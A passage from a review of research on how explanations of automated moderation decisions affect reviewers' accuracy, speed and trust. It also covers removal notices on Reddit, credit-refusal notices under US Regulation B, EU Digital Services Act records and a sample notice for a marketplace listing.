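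Highlights did not improve accuracy. When participants could see the classifier's prediction, adding highlights barely changed how often they agreed with it (53.5% without and 53.3% with), so the highlights did not help them recognise its mistakes. Shown without the prediction, highlights significantly increased misses and reduced false alarms. Carton and colleagues suspect that people concentrated on the marked words and overlooked toxic content elsewhere in the comment. Participants were also less likely to question a prediction that a comment was harmless, for which the classifier usually highlighted nothing.

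In another condition, the highlights came from a separate, simpler classifier that always marks the same toxic words, whatever the context. These highlights did not necessarily match the prediction beside them, but accuracy was 51.8%, not significantly different from accuracy with the faithful highlights. Faithfulness evidently did little to help people who could not tell what a highlight meant.

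A highlight identifies a fact but doesn't show how the rule applies to it. If the marketplace's classifier highlighted "amoxicillin" in both Listing 1 and Listing 2, both highlights would be accurate, but the reviewer would still have to work out whether the word in each listing refers to capsules or to a tin. Carton and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their result, suggesting that highlights may not make it clear enough how the marked words relate to the label. In their task, people could probably find the offensive words without help, and the hard part was judging how others would react to them.

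The tags in the Snapchat experiment do state that relation, and the explanations in *BIASX* state it at more length. The evidence that the application step is what makes an explanation useful is suggestive but not strong, because the experiments also differ in their participants, their tasks and the quality of their explanations. The Snapchat tags were mostly correct, while Carton and colleagues' classifier was mostly wrong. The tags also did not improve accuracy, even though they contain an application step.

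The results of the two experiments are more consistent on speed. Seeing the prediction slowed people down by 1.7 seconds per comment, and highlights removed that delay. These highlights contained no application step, so visual guidance alone can save time when people have a prediction to check. This makes it more plausible that the time saved at Snapchat came partly from the format of the tags, not only their content.

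### Preferences of experts and reward models

Stated preference is the easiest outcome to measure but the least reliable predictor of the other outcomes. In *BIASX*, 77% of participants given GPT-3.5's explanations and 78% of those given human explanations agreed that the explanations made them more aware of subtle stereotypes. Only the human explanations raised overall accuracy.

In *Is Explanation All You Need?* (2024), Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues asked 15 AI researchers to rate explanations of abusive language before and after seeing real examples. Beforehand, more than half expected an explanation to be "highly useful" compared with a label alone. After reading explanations by four language models, they lowered their ratings of usefulness by 48% on average and of trustworthiness by 64%. They most often noticed logical errors and vagueness. Some also reported cultural bias,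 such as stereotypes in the explanations themselves.

The models were small or old even then (the largest was a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2), so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current models. The participants were not moderators, and on average they described themselves as only moderately expert in abusive language. They also rejected 39% of the reference explanations, which were supposed to be correct. For one of the two datasets, these references only listed the hateful words in the text, which gives the same information as highlighting them.

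The survey is more informative about what people want. Eleven of the 15 experts wanted explanations that fit human reasoning, and three wanted ones that reflect the model's reasoning. One asked for an explanation that would "guide my own reasoning". Most of them wanted a justification more than a faithful explanation, even though their field is the study of how models work.

Preferences also matter because developers train language models on them. Developers use reward models, which score texts roughly as people would, to train other models or grade their output. Vecchi, Britto and colleagues (2026), in *HARM*, found that general-purpose reward models tend to give lower scores to explanations that name the stereotype in an offensive post.

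Four language models generated explanations for about 31,000 social media posts, each at three levels of information. At the lowest level, the model received only the post. The middle level added a human verdict on whether the post was offensive, and the highest also added the targeted group and the implied stereotype. Crowd workers then ranked the three explanations for a sample of 200 posts by how faithfully they explained the post. On average, they preferred the explanations written with more information.

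For offensive posts, the workers ranked the explanation written with the stereotype above the one written with only the verdict just 59% of the time. Two general-purpose reward models, ArmoRM and URM, scored the explanation with the stereotype higher in 28% and 23% of pairs. Language models acting as judges did so in 11%, although some of the remaining pairs may have been ties. Explanations with the sensitive language removed scored 37% higher on average.

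Vecchi and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which makes reward models score inoffensive wording higher. But an explanation of a subtly offensive post often has to state the offensive idea. If the explanation of the "too heavy for you" post cannot mention the stereotype that women are weak, it can say only something like "This comment is disrespectful", which does little more than restate the label. Training a guard model with such scores could teach it to leave out the application step in the cases where reviewers need it.

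The researchers also built their own reward model, HARM, which scored the explanation with the stereotype higher in 79% of pairs. They had trained it on the assumption that this explanation is better for offensive posts, so the figure mainly shows that it learned the assumption. HARM also chose this explanation more consistently than the crowd workers did, and a model that matched human judgement more closely would sometimes choose the other one.

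### Model-written explanations and professional reviewers

Calabrese and colleagues worked with professional moderators but used human-written explanations. *BIASX* included model-written explanations, but its participants were crowd workers. A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that measured how model-written explanations affect the speed or accuracy of professional moderators.

Some recent work comes close. *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes a small evaluation of explanations that three language models wrote to assist moderators, with 45 samples from each of five countries. Evaluators rated the explanations for fluency and helpfulness, and most preferred those by Aya-23. These stated preferences do not show whether anyone would moderate better with the explanations. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform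 Governance* (2026) concerns an earlier stage, when members of the public report illegal content under the European Union's Digital Services Act and a language model suggests reasons for the report.

Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) survey how platforms can use language models at each stage of moderation in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*. They say explanations at the review stage are mainly meant to help moderators judge faster, more accurately and more consistently. Their discussion of that stage cites no trial with professional moderators. The randomised trials it mentions come from academic peer review, where automated feedback led reviewers to write more specific comments. Those trials tested feedback on a reviewer's own writing, so they cannot show whether moderators will notice when a model's explanation only restates the rule.

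## When the classifier is wrong: persuasion and checking

Specific detail can make a wrong decision more convincing. Suppose the classifier flags Listing 2, the empty tin, and adds "It offers amoxicillin, a prescription-only medicine, for £10". The listing names amoxicillin, the drug needs a prescription, and the price is £10. Only "offers" is wrong, and a reviewer who confirms the three true details may feel she has checked the flag. If the classifier had only restated the rule, she would have had no details to confirm and might have read the listing more carefully.

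Researchers call it overreliance when people accept a classifier's wrong decision. The rate of overreliance can mislead on its own, because a reviewer who rejects every flag never overrelies. It helps to compare how often people accept right decisions with how often they accept wrong ones. An explanation that raises both rates equally has only persuaded people to accept more decisions, while one that widens the gap between the rates has helped them tell right decisions from wrong ones.

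### When checking is cheaper than deciding

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify an AI system's answer, and that verifying must take less effort than working out the answer again. Fok and Weld count an explanation as helpful if it contributes to complementary performance, which means that the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

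A person may have to try every turning to find out whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. If the system answers "yes" and draws a path, the person only has to follow the line and check that it never crosses a wall.

Even a poor system can be useful if people can check its answers. In another of their examples, someone sorts images into 1,000 categories with 80% accuracy, and the system is only 10% accurate. If its explanations let her recognise every correct answer, she can accept those and classify the rest herself. Her accuracy becomes 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80, or 82%.

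Explanations in the same format can differ in how easy they are to check. Fok and Weld compare two explanations that highlight text. The first answers the question of where Einstein was born by highlighting "born in Ulm" in a trusted source, and those words are enough to confirm the answer. The second labels a film review "positive" and highlights its praise for the special effects, although the review ends in disappointment. A reader has to go through the rest of the review to find out that the label is wrong.

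As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments. They judge that the explanations did not allow verification in 24 of them. In 21 of those tasks, people working with the system did no better than whichever of the two was better alone. In the remaining three, showing the system's answers and confidence scores without an explanation helped just as much. In the other five tasks, where the explanations did allow verification, the person and system together outperformed either alone. Biran and McKeown's justifications fail by this standard because, although they helped people judge a model's predictions, people who had them still did no better than the model on its own.

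The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the tasks themselves after the results were known. Two of the tasks involved multiple-choice questions about long texts, with written reasons for the suggested answers. Fok and Weld class the one that failed as unverifiable and the one that succeeded as verifiable. This may be justified, because people in the successful experiment could interact with the system. Classifying the tasks before running the experiments would be a stronger test of the theory.

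The theory gives a clear ranking of explanations for the marketplace:

| Explanation | What the reviewer has to do to check it |
|---|---|
| "The title begins with the word 'Empty', so the listing offers no medicine." | Read the title |
| "It offers 20 capsules of amoxicillin, a prescription-only medicine, for £10." | Find the capsules and the price in the listing, and look up the drug if necessary |
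| "The seller's account shows a suspicious pattern of activity." | Obtain the account's records, learn what the pattern is and find out how many honest sellers match it |

The claim about the seller is specific to this case, but the reviewer can only believe it or ignore it. More detail would not necessarily help. "The seller made 14 sales between 2 and 4 a.m." sounds better supported than "a suspicious pattern", but it is no easier to check unless the reviewer can see the sales.

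Checking the facts in an explanation may also fail to show whether the decision is right. A reviewer might confirm all four signs of fraud in the camera listing in a minute, and there would still be a 14% chance that the seller was honest. Fok and Weld make a similar point about predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, which nobody can verify at the time of the decision.

For some answers, checking the explanation can also confirm the answer but can't refute it. A drawn path that runs into a wall shows that the system's solution is wrong, but the maze may have another path. Likewise, a reviewer who finds the tin empty has disproved the stated reason for the flag but must still check the other clauses, so the explanation saves her little time.

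Fok and Weld consider verifiability more important than faithfulness for a single decision, which fits the case of a reviewer who only has to confirm one flag. They also object to the usual definition of overreliance. If a person is right 60% of the time and a system is right 99.999% of the time, following the system is sensible even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. They would prefer to judge the person's strategy by what that person could have known. By that standard, a reviewer who accepts "a suspicious pattern" from a classifier with an excellent record may be acting reasonably. But her review then adds nothing, and the marketplace could save money by dropping it.

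### Explanations that contain nothing

People may accept an explanation that gives them nothing to check. In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library copying machine to let her go first to copy five pages. When she gave no reason, 60% agreed. When she said she was in a rush, 94% agreed. When she asked, "May I use the xerox machine, because I have to make copies?", 93% agreed, although everyone who uses a copying machine has to make copies.

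Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, repeated the idea with a mock-up of a nutrition app. They call an explanation placebic if it has the form of a reason but conveys no information. One example is "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The corresponding real explanation said that the algorithm would use the details to calculate the need for calories and nutrients. Thirty people took part, with ten in each of three groups: no explanation, placebic explanations and real ones. Afterwards they rated their agreement with statements about the app from 1 to 5. The median ratings were:

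| Statement | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm's information is truthful | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| The information is believable | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The app and its algorithm are trustworthy | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| The algorithm helps me achieve my goals | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| I trust the algorithm and its recommendations | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| The explanations made the algorithm more understandable | 1 | 4 | 5 |

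On four of the five statements about trust, placebic explanations did as well as real ones. On the most direct statement, "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations", they scored halfway between real explanations and no explanation. Six of the ten people given real explanations strongly agreed with it, compared with three of the ten given placebic ones.

The explanations may also have affected what people did. Participants chose meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. None of the ten people without explanations chose the salad, compared with four in each of the other groups. These numbers are too small to establish an effect. If placebic explanations made no difference, and four of the 20 people in the placebic and no-explanation groups would have chosen salad anyway, all four would have been in the same group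 about 9% of the time.

One of the placebic explanations also contained some information, because it included a promise that participants would get the best result by following the recommendation, "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason is circular, but all four people in that group who chose the salad said that they wanted the best result for the mother.

Other experiments found that poor explanations can reduce people's confidence. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people significantly underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had people guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. People tended to follow their own intuition, and those given plausible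 but unfaithful explanations were less likely to follow the AI. People can judge a photograph or a song for themselves, so they may notice when an explanation doesn't fit. The users of the nutrition app couldn't see how it chose meals.

Ratings can show whether people find an explanation clear and whether they dislike getting none, and a marketplace has reasons to care about both. They cannot show whether the explanation was informative or would help anyone catch a mistake. Eiband and colleagues therefore recommend including a placebic explanation as a baseline in experiments. The marketplace could compare D with a placebic explanation such as "We flagged this listing because our system identified it as a violation." If reviewers rated both the same, the rating would reflect only that a reason was given.

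### Arguments for and against

Tim Miller, who argued that people's questions are contrastive, has also proposed an alternative to recommending one answer and defending it. In his evaluative AI, the system presents evidence for and against several options and leaves the choice to the person. For Listing 2, it might present the following:

| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited medicine | The listing names amoxicillin and asks for £10. | The title begins with "Empty", and the item is "for display". |
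| Permitted collectable | The item is a tin from the 1970s. | The tin carries the name of a prescription medicine. |

The word "Empty" now appears in the explanation even if the classifier leans towards a flag. Fok and Weld's maze suggests another benefit. Suppose a person has to decide which of the maze's three exits has the shortest route. Seeing a path to one exit would not help much, because they would still have to find paths to the others. If they saw the shortest path to each exit, they could compare them. Fok and Weld expect this to produce complementary performance, although they did not test it. They also warn that methods that force people to think can take more time and effort and leave them less satisfied.

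The experiment in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* tested evaluative AI on reports of illegal content. Its 450 participants, all living in Germany, looked through a feed of 12 posts. Two were illegal under German law, for example because they incited hatred or offered drugs for sale. For each illegal post, participants had to choose the legal provision it violated, write their reasons and decide what the platform should do.

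One group of 150 had no help. Another saw a single suggested provision with a short rationale, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions. In both groups with help, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other. The two forms of help compare as follows:

| | One suggestion with a rationale | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
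| Chose the right provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The 28-point difference when the AI was wrong is much too large to attribute to chance. The difference when it was right is not statistically significant, but the researchers could not show that the two formats were equivalent either. The evidence that a single suggestion is faster is borderline.

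Which format leads to more correct choices depends on how often the AI is wrong. If e is the share of cases in which it is wrong, the expected accuracy is:

single suggestion: 86.7 − 40.7e
arguments for and against: 82.0 − 8.0e

The two formats give equal overall accuracy when e is about 14%, though the true figure could be quite different because the 4.7-point difference at e = 0 is uncertain. Suppose these rates applied to a marketplace where 900 of every 1,000 flags are right. Overall accuracy would be about 83% with a single suggestion and 81% with arguments for and against. However, reviewers would correct 46 of the 100 wrong flags with a single suggestion and 74 with arguments on both sides. A marketplace that looked only at overall accuracy would therefore choose the format in which reviewers catch fewer of the classifier's errors.

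Wrong suggestions misled people most when they were close to the right answer, such as the provision on incitement to crime for a post that broke the one on hate speech. When the suggested provision had nothing to do with the post, people were much more likely to choose the right one, and arguments on both sides helped less.

Another difference between the two formats could explain part of the result. The interface highlighted the suggested provision in advance for the group with a single suggestion, but nothing for the group with arguments on both sides. Some people may have accepted the wrong provision because it was already highlighted, whatever they thought of the rationale. Testing a group with a single rationale and no highlighted option would show how much this mattered. However, when the AI was wrong, the researchers gave the wrong provision stronger supporting arguments than its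 competitors, so the task was not easy for the evaluative format.

Choosing the right provision did not lead to better reasons. Two trained coders rated participants' written reasons on four criteria and found no reliable differences between the three groups. According to the paper's abstract, however, a single rationale can make people's own reasons worse than they would be unaided. Arguments on both sides also did not make people more lenient when the AI suggested too broad a provision. In those cases, 91.7% of the group given both sides chose a severe action such as removal, compared with 81.5% of the group given a single suggestion, a difference that could be due to chance.

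### Answers that people cannot check

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tried to remove the possibility of checking altogether. They gave high-school graduates difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants could follow an argument about such problems but generally could not solve them. Each person judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, of which four were right, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people:

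| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Reasons why the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Reasons why it may be right and why it may be wrong | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| A summary of the model's written reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |

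The abstract calls one-sided explanations and written reasoning "persuasive but not informative", but the results are more favourable to them. One-sided reasons raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8 points and of right answers by 13.6. Every kind of explanation widened the gap between the acceptance of right and wrong answers, and the full reasoning widened it as much as arguments on both sides did. False trust, which the paper defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest in the group with no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% for one-sided reasons and 40.9% for arguments on both sides. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements, so many of these differences could be due to chance.

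The better-supported finding is that the odds of people accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with one-sided reasons as with reasons on both sides (p = 0.017). The reasons against an answer did not have to identify a real mistake. In the paper's example, the answer is right, and the reasons against it are errors someone might make on such a problem, such as getting a sign wrong. Such warnings could accompany almost any answer. They may have worked partly by making people more cautious in general, since people also accepted right answers less often when given reasons on both sides, by about six points.

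Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the model had reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations and only 56.5% of the full reasoning texts. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the one-sided explanations afterwards from only the problem and the answer, so the ratings measured whether people felt they understood. That feeling was not a good guide to whether the answers were correct either. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they did not.

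### Evidence on the same screen

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants evaluated eight claims from fact-checking websites, including one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. A language model judged each claim true or false, gave its certainty as a percentage, and was right in half of the cases. Participants could check a verdict by clicking to open the two documents behind it. They had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

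One group received explanations of the verdict, and another received explanations of why the model was more or less certain. The control group received a label restatement, such as "The AI system has judged this claim to be False, with 31% certainty." The groups used the verdicts this often:

| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label restatement | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 |
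| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 |

The groups did not differ reliably, so the explanations did not clearly increase or reduce overreliance. Participants still rated reasons for the verdict as more useful than the restatement, another case in which ratings improved but decisions did not change.

The documents seem to have mattered more than the explanations. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In the group with label restatements, 83% did so, compared with 55% and 57% in the other groups. Explanations apparently replaced some of the reading without making the decisions noticeably better or worse.

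People also used the documents to detect misleading explanations. Several said they compared the two and lost trust in the system when the explanation and the documents conflicted. Quotations from the documents made this easier. For the windmill claim, the explanation quoted a statement that a good site could repay the energy "in three years or less", and a reader could search for those words. Quoting the word "Empty" from a listing has the same advantage. The reasons for uncertainty were harder to use, and some participants found them contradictory or confusing.

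Quotations could still persuade people wrongly. The researchers had deleted the names of the sources, so some participants judged a document's reliability by its style or by whether it contained statistics. Statistics can therefore make evidence more convincing even when readers don't know their source. Warren and colleagues also caution that a selective quotation could mislead people, especially if the documents are long.

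Every group had access to the documents, so the experiment cannot show that access prevented overreliance. Testing that would require another group that received the explanations without the documents. Where the documents appear may also matter. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the AI's answers included links to outside sources, and people followed the links only 10% to 28% of the time. A marketplace that puts the seller's records on a separate page could expect many reviewers not to open it.

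### Why the findings differ

Palod and colleagues warn that explanations create false trust, while Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause overreliance, but their results are similar. One-sided reasons raised acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8 points in the exam experiment and 4.0 points in the fact-checking experiment, and both increases could be due to chance.

The two groups differed more in how well they did overall. The exam participants accepted about half of the wrong answers, while the fact-checkers used only about a third of the wrong verdicts. Access to evidence is a likely reason. The fact-checkers could also choose "do more research" without claiming that the verdict was wrong, which made it easier to turn down.

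To catch a classifier's mistake, people need to be able to apply the rule as well as see the facts. In the experiment on illegal content, participants could read the whole post, but most of those given a single wrong suggestion still chose the wrong provision. They probably lacked legal knowledge, and without it, a provision that almost fits is hard to recognise as wrong. The Snapchat moderators knew their policy and could read the posts, and wrong tags did not noticeably reduce their accuracy.

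A reviewer who knows the rules can easily check the facts of Listing 2 and apply the rule to them, because one word shows that the tin is empty and nobody would call an empty tin a medicine. Listing 3, the amoxicillin for aquarium fish, is a borderline case, so an explanation that only quotes its facts may persuade her of the wrong answer even though it is easy to check. Arguments for and against would at least show her that how the rule applies is open to dispute.

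The type of explanation matters most when the item is long. One-sided reasons for flagging Listing 2 would omit the word "Empty", but the reviewer can see it for herself. If a classifier flags a two-hour video for a violent scene, and the narrator later says the scene comes from a training exercise, the reviewer may never reach that part. Reasons against the flag could direct her to it.

Since arguments on both sides take longer to read, *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* suggests reserving them for uncertain or high-risk cases, such as those where the model's confidence is low. This would suit Listing 3 if the classifier scored it as borderline, but it would not help with confident mistakes. A classifier that reacts to the word "amoxicillin" may assign the same high confidence to the empty tin as to the capsules, and the reviewer would then see only the reasons for the mistaken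 flag.

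## Notices to people who do not know the rule

Professional moderators already know their policy, so they learn little from a quoted clause. The seller of Listing 1 may never have read the policy, and needs the rule to know what to do next. Suppose the marketplace removes the listing and sends only the facts: "It offers 20 capsules of amoxicillin for £10." The seller might guess that 20 capsules is too many and list ten instead, or guess that the site bans everything medicinal and stop selling vitamin tablets, which the policy allows.

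Sellers also need to know the rule to contest the decision. A seller can dispute the facts, or accept them and deny that they fall under the rule. The seller of Listing 3, the capsules for aquarium fish, has only the second argument, and cannot make it without knowing that the clause covers "prescription medicines". Quoting the clause also commits the marketplace to treating other sellers the same way, as Schauer says of reasons in general.

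### Explanations and later behaviour on Reddit

Reddit is a discussion site made up of communities, each with its own rules and moderators. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues) surveyed 907 users a few hours after moderators removed their posts. Of these users, 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37% did not understand why it had happened. Users who had read the community's guidelines or received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair.

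In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) studied a sample of 32 million posts. They used a statistical model to sort the removal explanations by topic, then used regression to relate the explanations to users' later posts. Offering an explanation was associated with lower odds of future removals. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

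Many of the explanations probably quoted or paraphrased a rule, since they often taught users the community's norms. The study is therefore some evidence that restating the rule helps people who don't know it. The result for bots also supports this, since a bot is likely to send a stock message. The study did not test whether adding facts about the post would help people more.

The study was also observational. If moderators tended to explain removals to users who had made honest mistakes but not to persistent offenders, the users who received explanations would have had fewer later removals anyway. Regression can adjust for such differences only if they are recorded in the data.

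A newer analysis by Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu partly supports the result. A university news release, *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026), reports that they examined about 10,000 users and more than 99,000 posts in 40 subreddits. After having a post removed, users tended to break fewer rules and receive more upvotes (approval votes from other users). Both effects were stronger when users received an explanation or guidelines.

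People who see an explanation given to someone else may learn less from it. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023), in *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, identified 636 removal explanations that moderators of two large subreddits posted in June 2022. They matched people who had commented in the same threads with similar users who had not seen an explanation. The bystanders later posted more, but the quality of their posts did not significantly improve. The researchers counted anyone who commented in the thread as exposed, so some bystanders may never have read the explanation.

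*Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) compared kinds of explanation in 11.8 million moderation events from 2021 to 2025. Every user in the data received an explanation, so the study cannot show whether explaining a removal works better than not explaining it. The researchers counted users as resistant if moderators later removed an unusually large share of their posts.

Users showed more resistance when messages were longer and more elaborate. This association was over four times as strong for harmful or illegal content as for problems with the user's account, such as the account being too new. Users showed less resistance when messages contained more causal reasoning. When messages spelled out their logic, users showed less resistance to formatting rules but more resistance when the problem was the account. This makes sense, because users can correct a title but not the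 age of their account.

"Resistant" users in this study include people who did not understand the rule and broke it again. Moderators may also write their longest messages to the people who have already caused the most trouble. The study does not show that detail provokes people, but it is a reason for moderators to keep notices short.

### Refusing credit in the United States

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, covers the notices that lenders send to applicants they refuse. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the reasons given "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)" for the decision. It is not enough to say that the decision followed the lender's "internal standards or policies", or that the applicant did not reach the qualifying score. A lender can leave the reasons out of the first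 notice, but must then tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them.

The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, considers a less obvious case. A lender refuses a loan because the applicant's credit report shows overdue debts. Another law requires the lender to disclose that it used the report, but this disclosure does not satisfy Regulation B, because it identifies only where the lender found the reason. The lender must also say that it refused the application because of the overdue debts.

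The commentary also requires the reasons to describe the factors that the lender "actually considered or scored", even if the applicant cannot see what a factor has to do with credit. A plausible justification written afterwards is not enough. If a computer passes an application and a person then refuses it, the reasons must come from the person's assessment.

However, the lender does not have to explain how it applied the rule to the applicant. According to the commentary, it "need not describe how or why" a factor counted against the applicant, and "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. Every applicant has lived somewhere for some length of time, so this phrase alone does not distinguish one applicant from another. The applicant can probably guess that the period was too short. It is harder to guess whether a car was too old or too new when the reason given is "age of automobile",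 another of the commentary's examples.

| Reason in the notice | Is it enough under Regulation B? |
|---|---|
| "You did not meet our lending policy." | No |
| "Your score was below our pass mark." | No |
| "We obtained your credit report." | No |
| "Length of residence" | Yes, if it was a principal reason |
| "Your repayments are 46% of your income, and our limit is 40%." | Yes, on the same condition, and it says more than the lender has to |

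When a lender uses a scoring system, it also has to work out which reasons were the principal ones. The commentary accepts more than one method. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or below the average for all applicants. Suppose the pass mark is 50 and an applicant scores 34:

| Factor | Applicant | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
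|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment history | 20 | 25 | 5 | 32 | 12 |
| Debts relative to income | 10 | 18 | 8 | 19 | 9 |
| Length of residence | 4 | 8 | 4 | 9 | 5 |

The main reason is debt under the first method and repayment history under the second. Neither is false, because the two methods address different contrastive questions. The comparison with people who only just passed is probably more useful to an applicant who wants to pass next time. The lender can list both factors, but according to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

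The CFPB also issued two circulars on lenders that use algorithms. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered notices for decisions that rely on complex algorithms. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) covered the proper use of the bureau's sample forms, which list common reasons for a lender to tick. Mogilnicki and Stein (2023), in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law*, objected that the later circular contradicted the law it was meant to interpret. The bureau withdrew the 2022 circular on May 12, 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). It is uncertain whether the 2023 circular is still in effect.

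The withdrawal did not change the regulation itself. The bureau amended Regulation B in 2026, and National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* lists the core changes. They end liability under the regulation for practices that are neutral on their face but have unequal effects, narrow the ban on discouraging applicants, and restrict some special lending programmes. None of them concerns refusal notices. National Mortgage Professional's July 2026 column *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports the agency's position that using a machine-learning model does not relieve a lender of its disclosure duties.

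### Removing content in the European Union

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms, requires a platform that removes a user's content to state the facts and circumstances it relied on and the ground for its decision. Under Article 17, the platform must also explain why the content falls under that ground. This is the application step, which lenders may omit under Regulation B. Explanation B would give only the ground, and D would leave the ground implied.

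Platforms also submit a record of each decision to a public register, the DSA Transparency Database. For *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected all 630.27 million records that eight large platforms submitted in the second half of 2025. That is about 40 records a second, too many for people to write one by one.

The law requires platforms to submit records "without undue delay". LinkedIn and Snapchat generally submitted them on the day of the decision, while the median delay was 17.6 days for TikTok and 30.9 days for X.

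Trujillo and colleagues also summarise earlier studies of the records, which found that platforms often chose broad or generic categories. Platforms mostly reported a violation of their terms of service without naming the provision, and made little use of the optional fields that could have supplied context. Researchers found the same problems a year after the database opened, and Trujillo and colleagues conclude that many of the known issues remain unresolved.

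A record of this kind for Listing 1 might read "Unsafe products: violation of our terms of service". This gives the seller less information than explanation B does, because it doesn't identify the clause. Some researchers have tried using language models to match TikTok's records to the most relevant clauses of its policy. The results may be useful for studying enforcement in bulk, but the clause a model infers afterwards may not be the one TikTok applied.

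The database is an imperfect guide to what users receive. Its records don't include the removed content, so an outsider cannot check whether a post fell under the stated ground, and the notice to the user may contain more detail than the record. Some notices evidently give very little explanation. One participant in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), an interview study, describes TikTok's notices as reading "This content was removed because of a Community Guidelines violation," which is a label restatement. Ma and Kou (2023) interviewed 28 YouTubers about moderation for *Defaulting to boilerplate answers, they didn't engage in a genuine conversation*, whose title quotes a complaint about the replies creators receive.

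### A notice for Listing 1

The following notice would give the seller of the capsules both the facts and the ground:

> We have removed your listing "Amoxicillin 500 mg, 20 capsules, unopened, £10". Under our rule on medicines, "listings may not offer prescription medicines for sale." Your listing offers amoxicillin for £10, and amoxicillin is available only on prescription, so we treat this as an offer of a prescription medicine. If we have misread your listing, or you think the rule does not cover it, you can ask for a review and tell us which part is wrong.

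The opening sentence identifies the listing, which matters to a seller who has 50 of them. The seller can work out from the rule that penicillin tablets would also be a problem but vitamin tablets would not. The third paragraph states the facts and connects them to the rule, using a claim about amoxicillin that the seller can look up. The notice is under 100 words.

The last paragraph is useful only because of the two before it. Someone told "You violated our guidelines" can reply only "No, I didn't", so the reviewer does not know which claim to check.

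The notice for Listing 3 would also need to explain why capsules sold for fish count as a prescription medicine, because the seller may accept every fact and still disagree.

A computer can fill in the title and the clause. The third paragraph is harder to automate, because a template that inserts any drug named in the title would describe the seller's empty tin as capsules. The paragraph should also state what actually led to the removal. If the classifier only queues listings and a reviewer removes this one because it offers capsules, the notice should give the reviewer's reason, just as a lender must give the reasons of the person who refused the loan. If the classifier removes the listing by itself because it contains the word "amoxicillin", a notice that cites the capsules gives a sound reason for the removal but not the one the classifier acted on.

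### What a notice can leave out

Some may object that detailed notices teach people to evade enforcement. The Reddit studies cannot rule this out, because a user will have fewer posts removed whether they stop writing forbidden posts or learn to disguise them. Explanations can also encourage users to keep posting, and Zhou and colleagues note that it is unclear whether this reflects "genuine norm compliance or strategic circumvention". The rise in upvotes that Shan and Qiu found suggests that at least some users wrote better posts, since disguising a violation would not obviously make a post more popular. Reviewers could test this more directly by examining a sample of later posts that stayed up, without knowing which users had received explanations.

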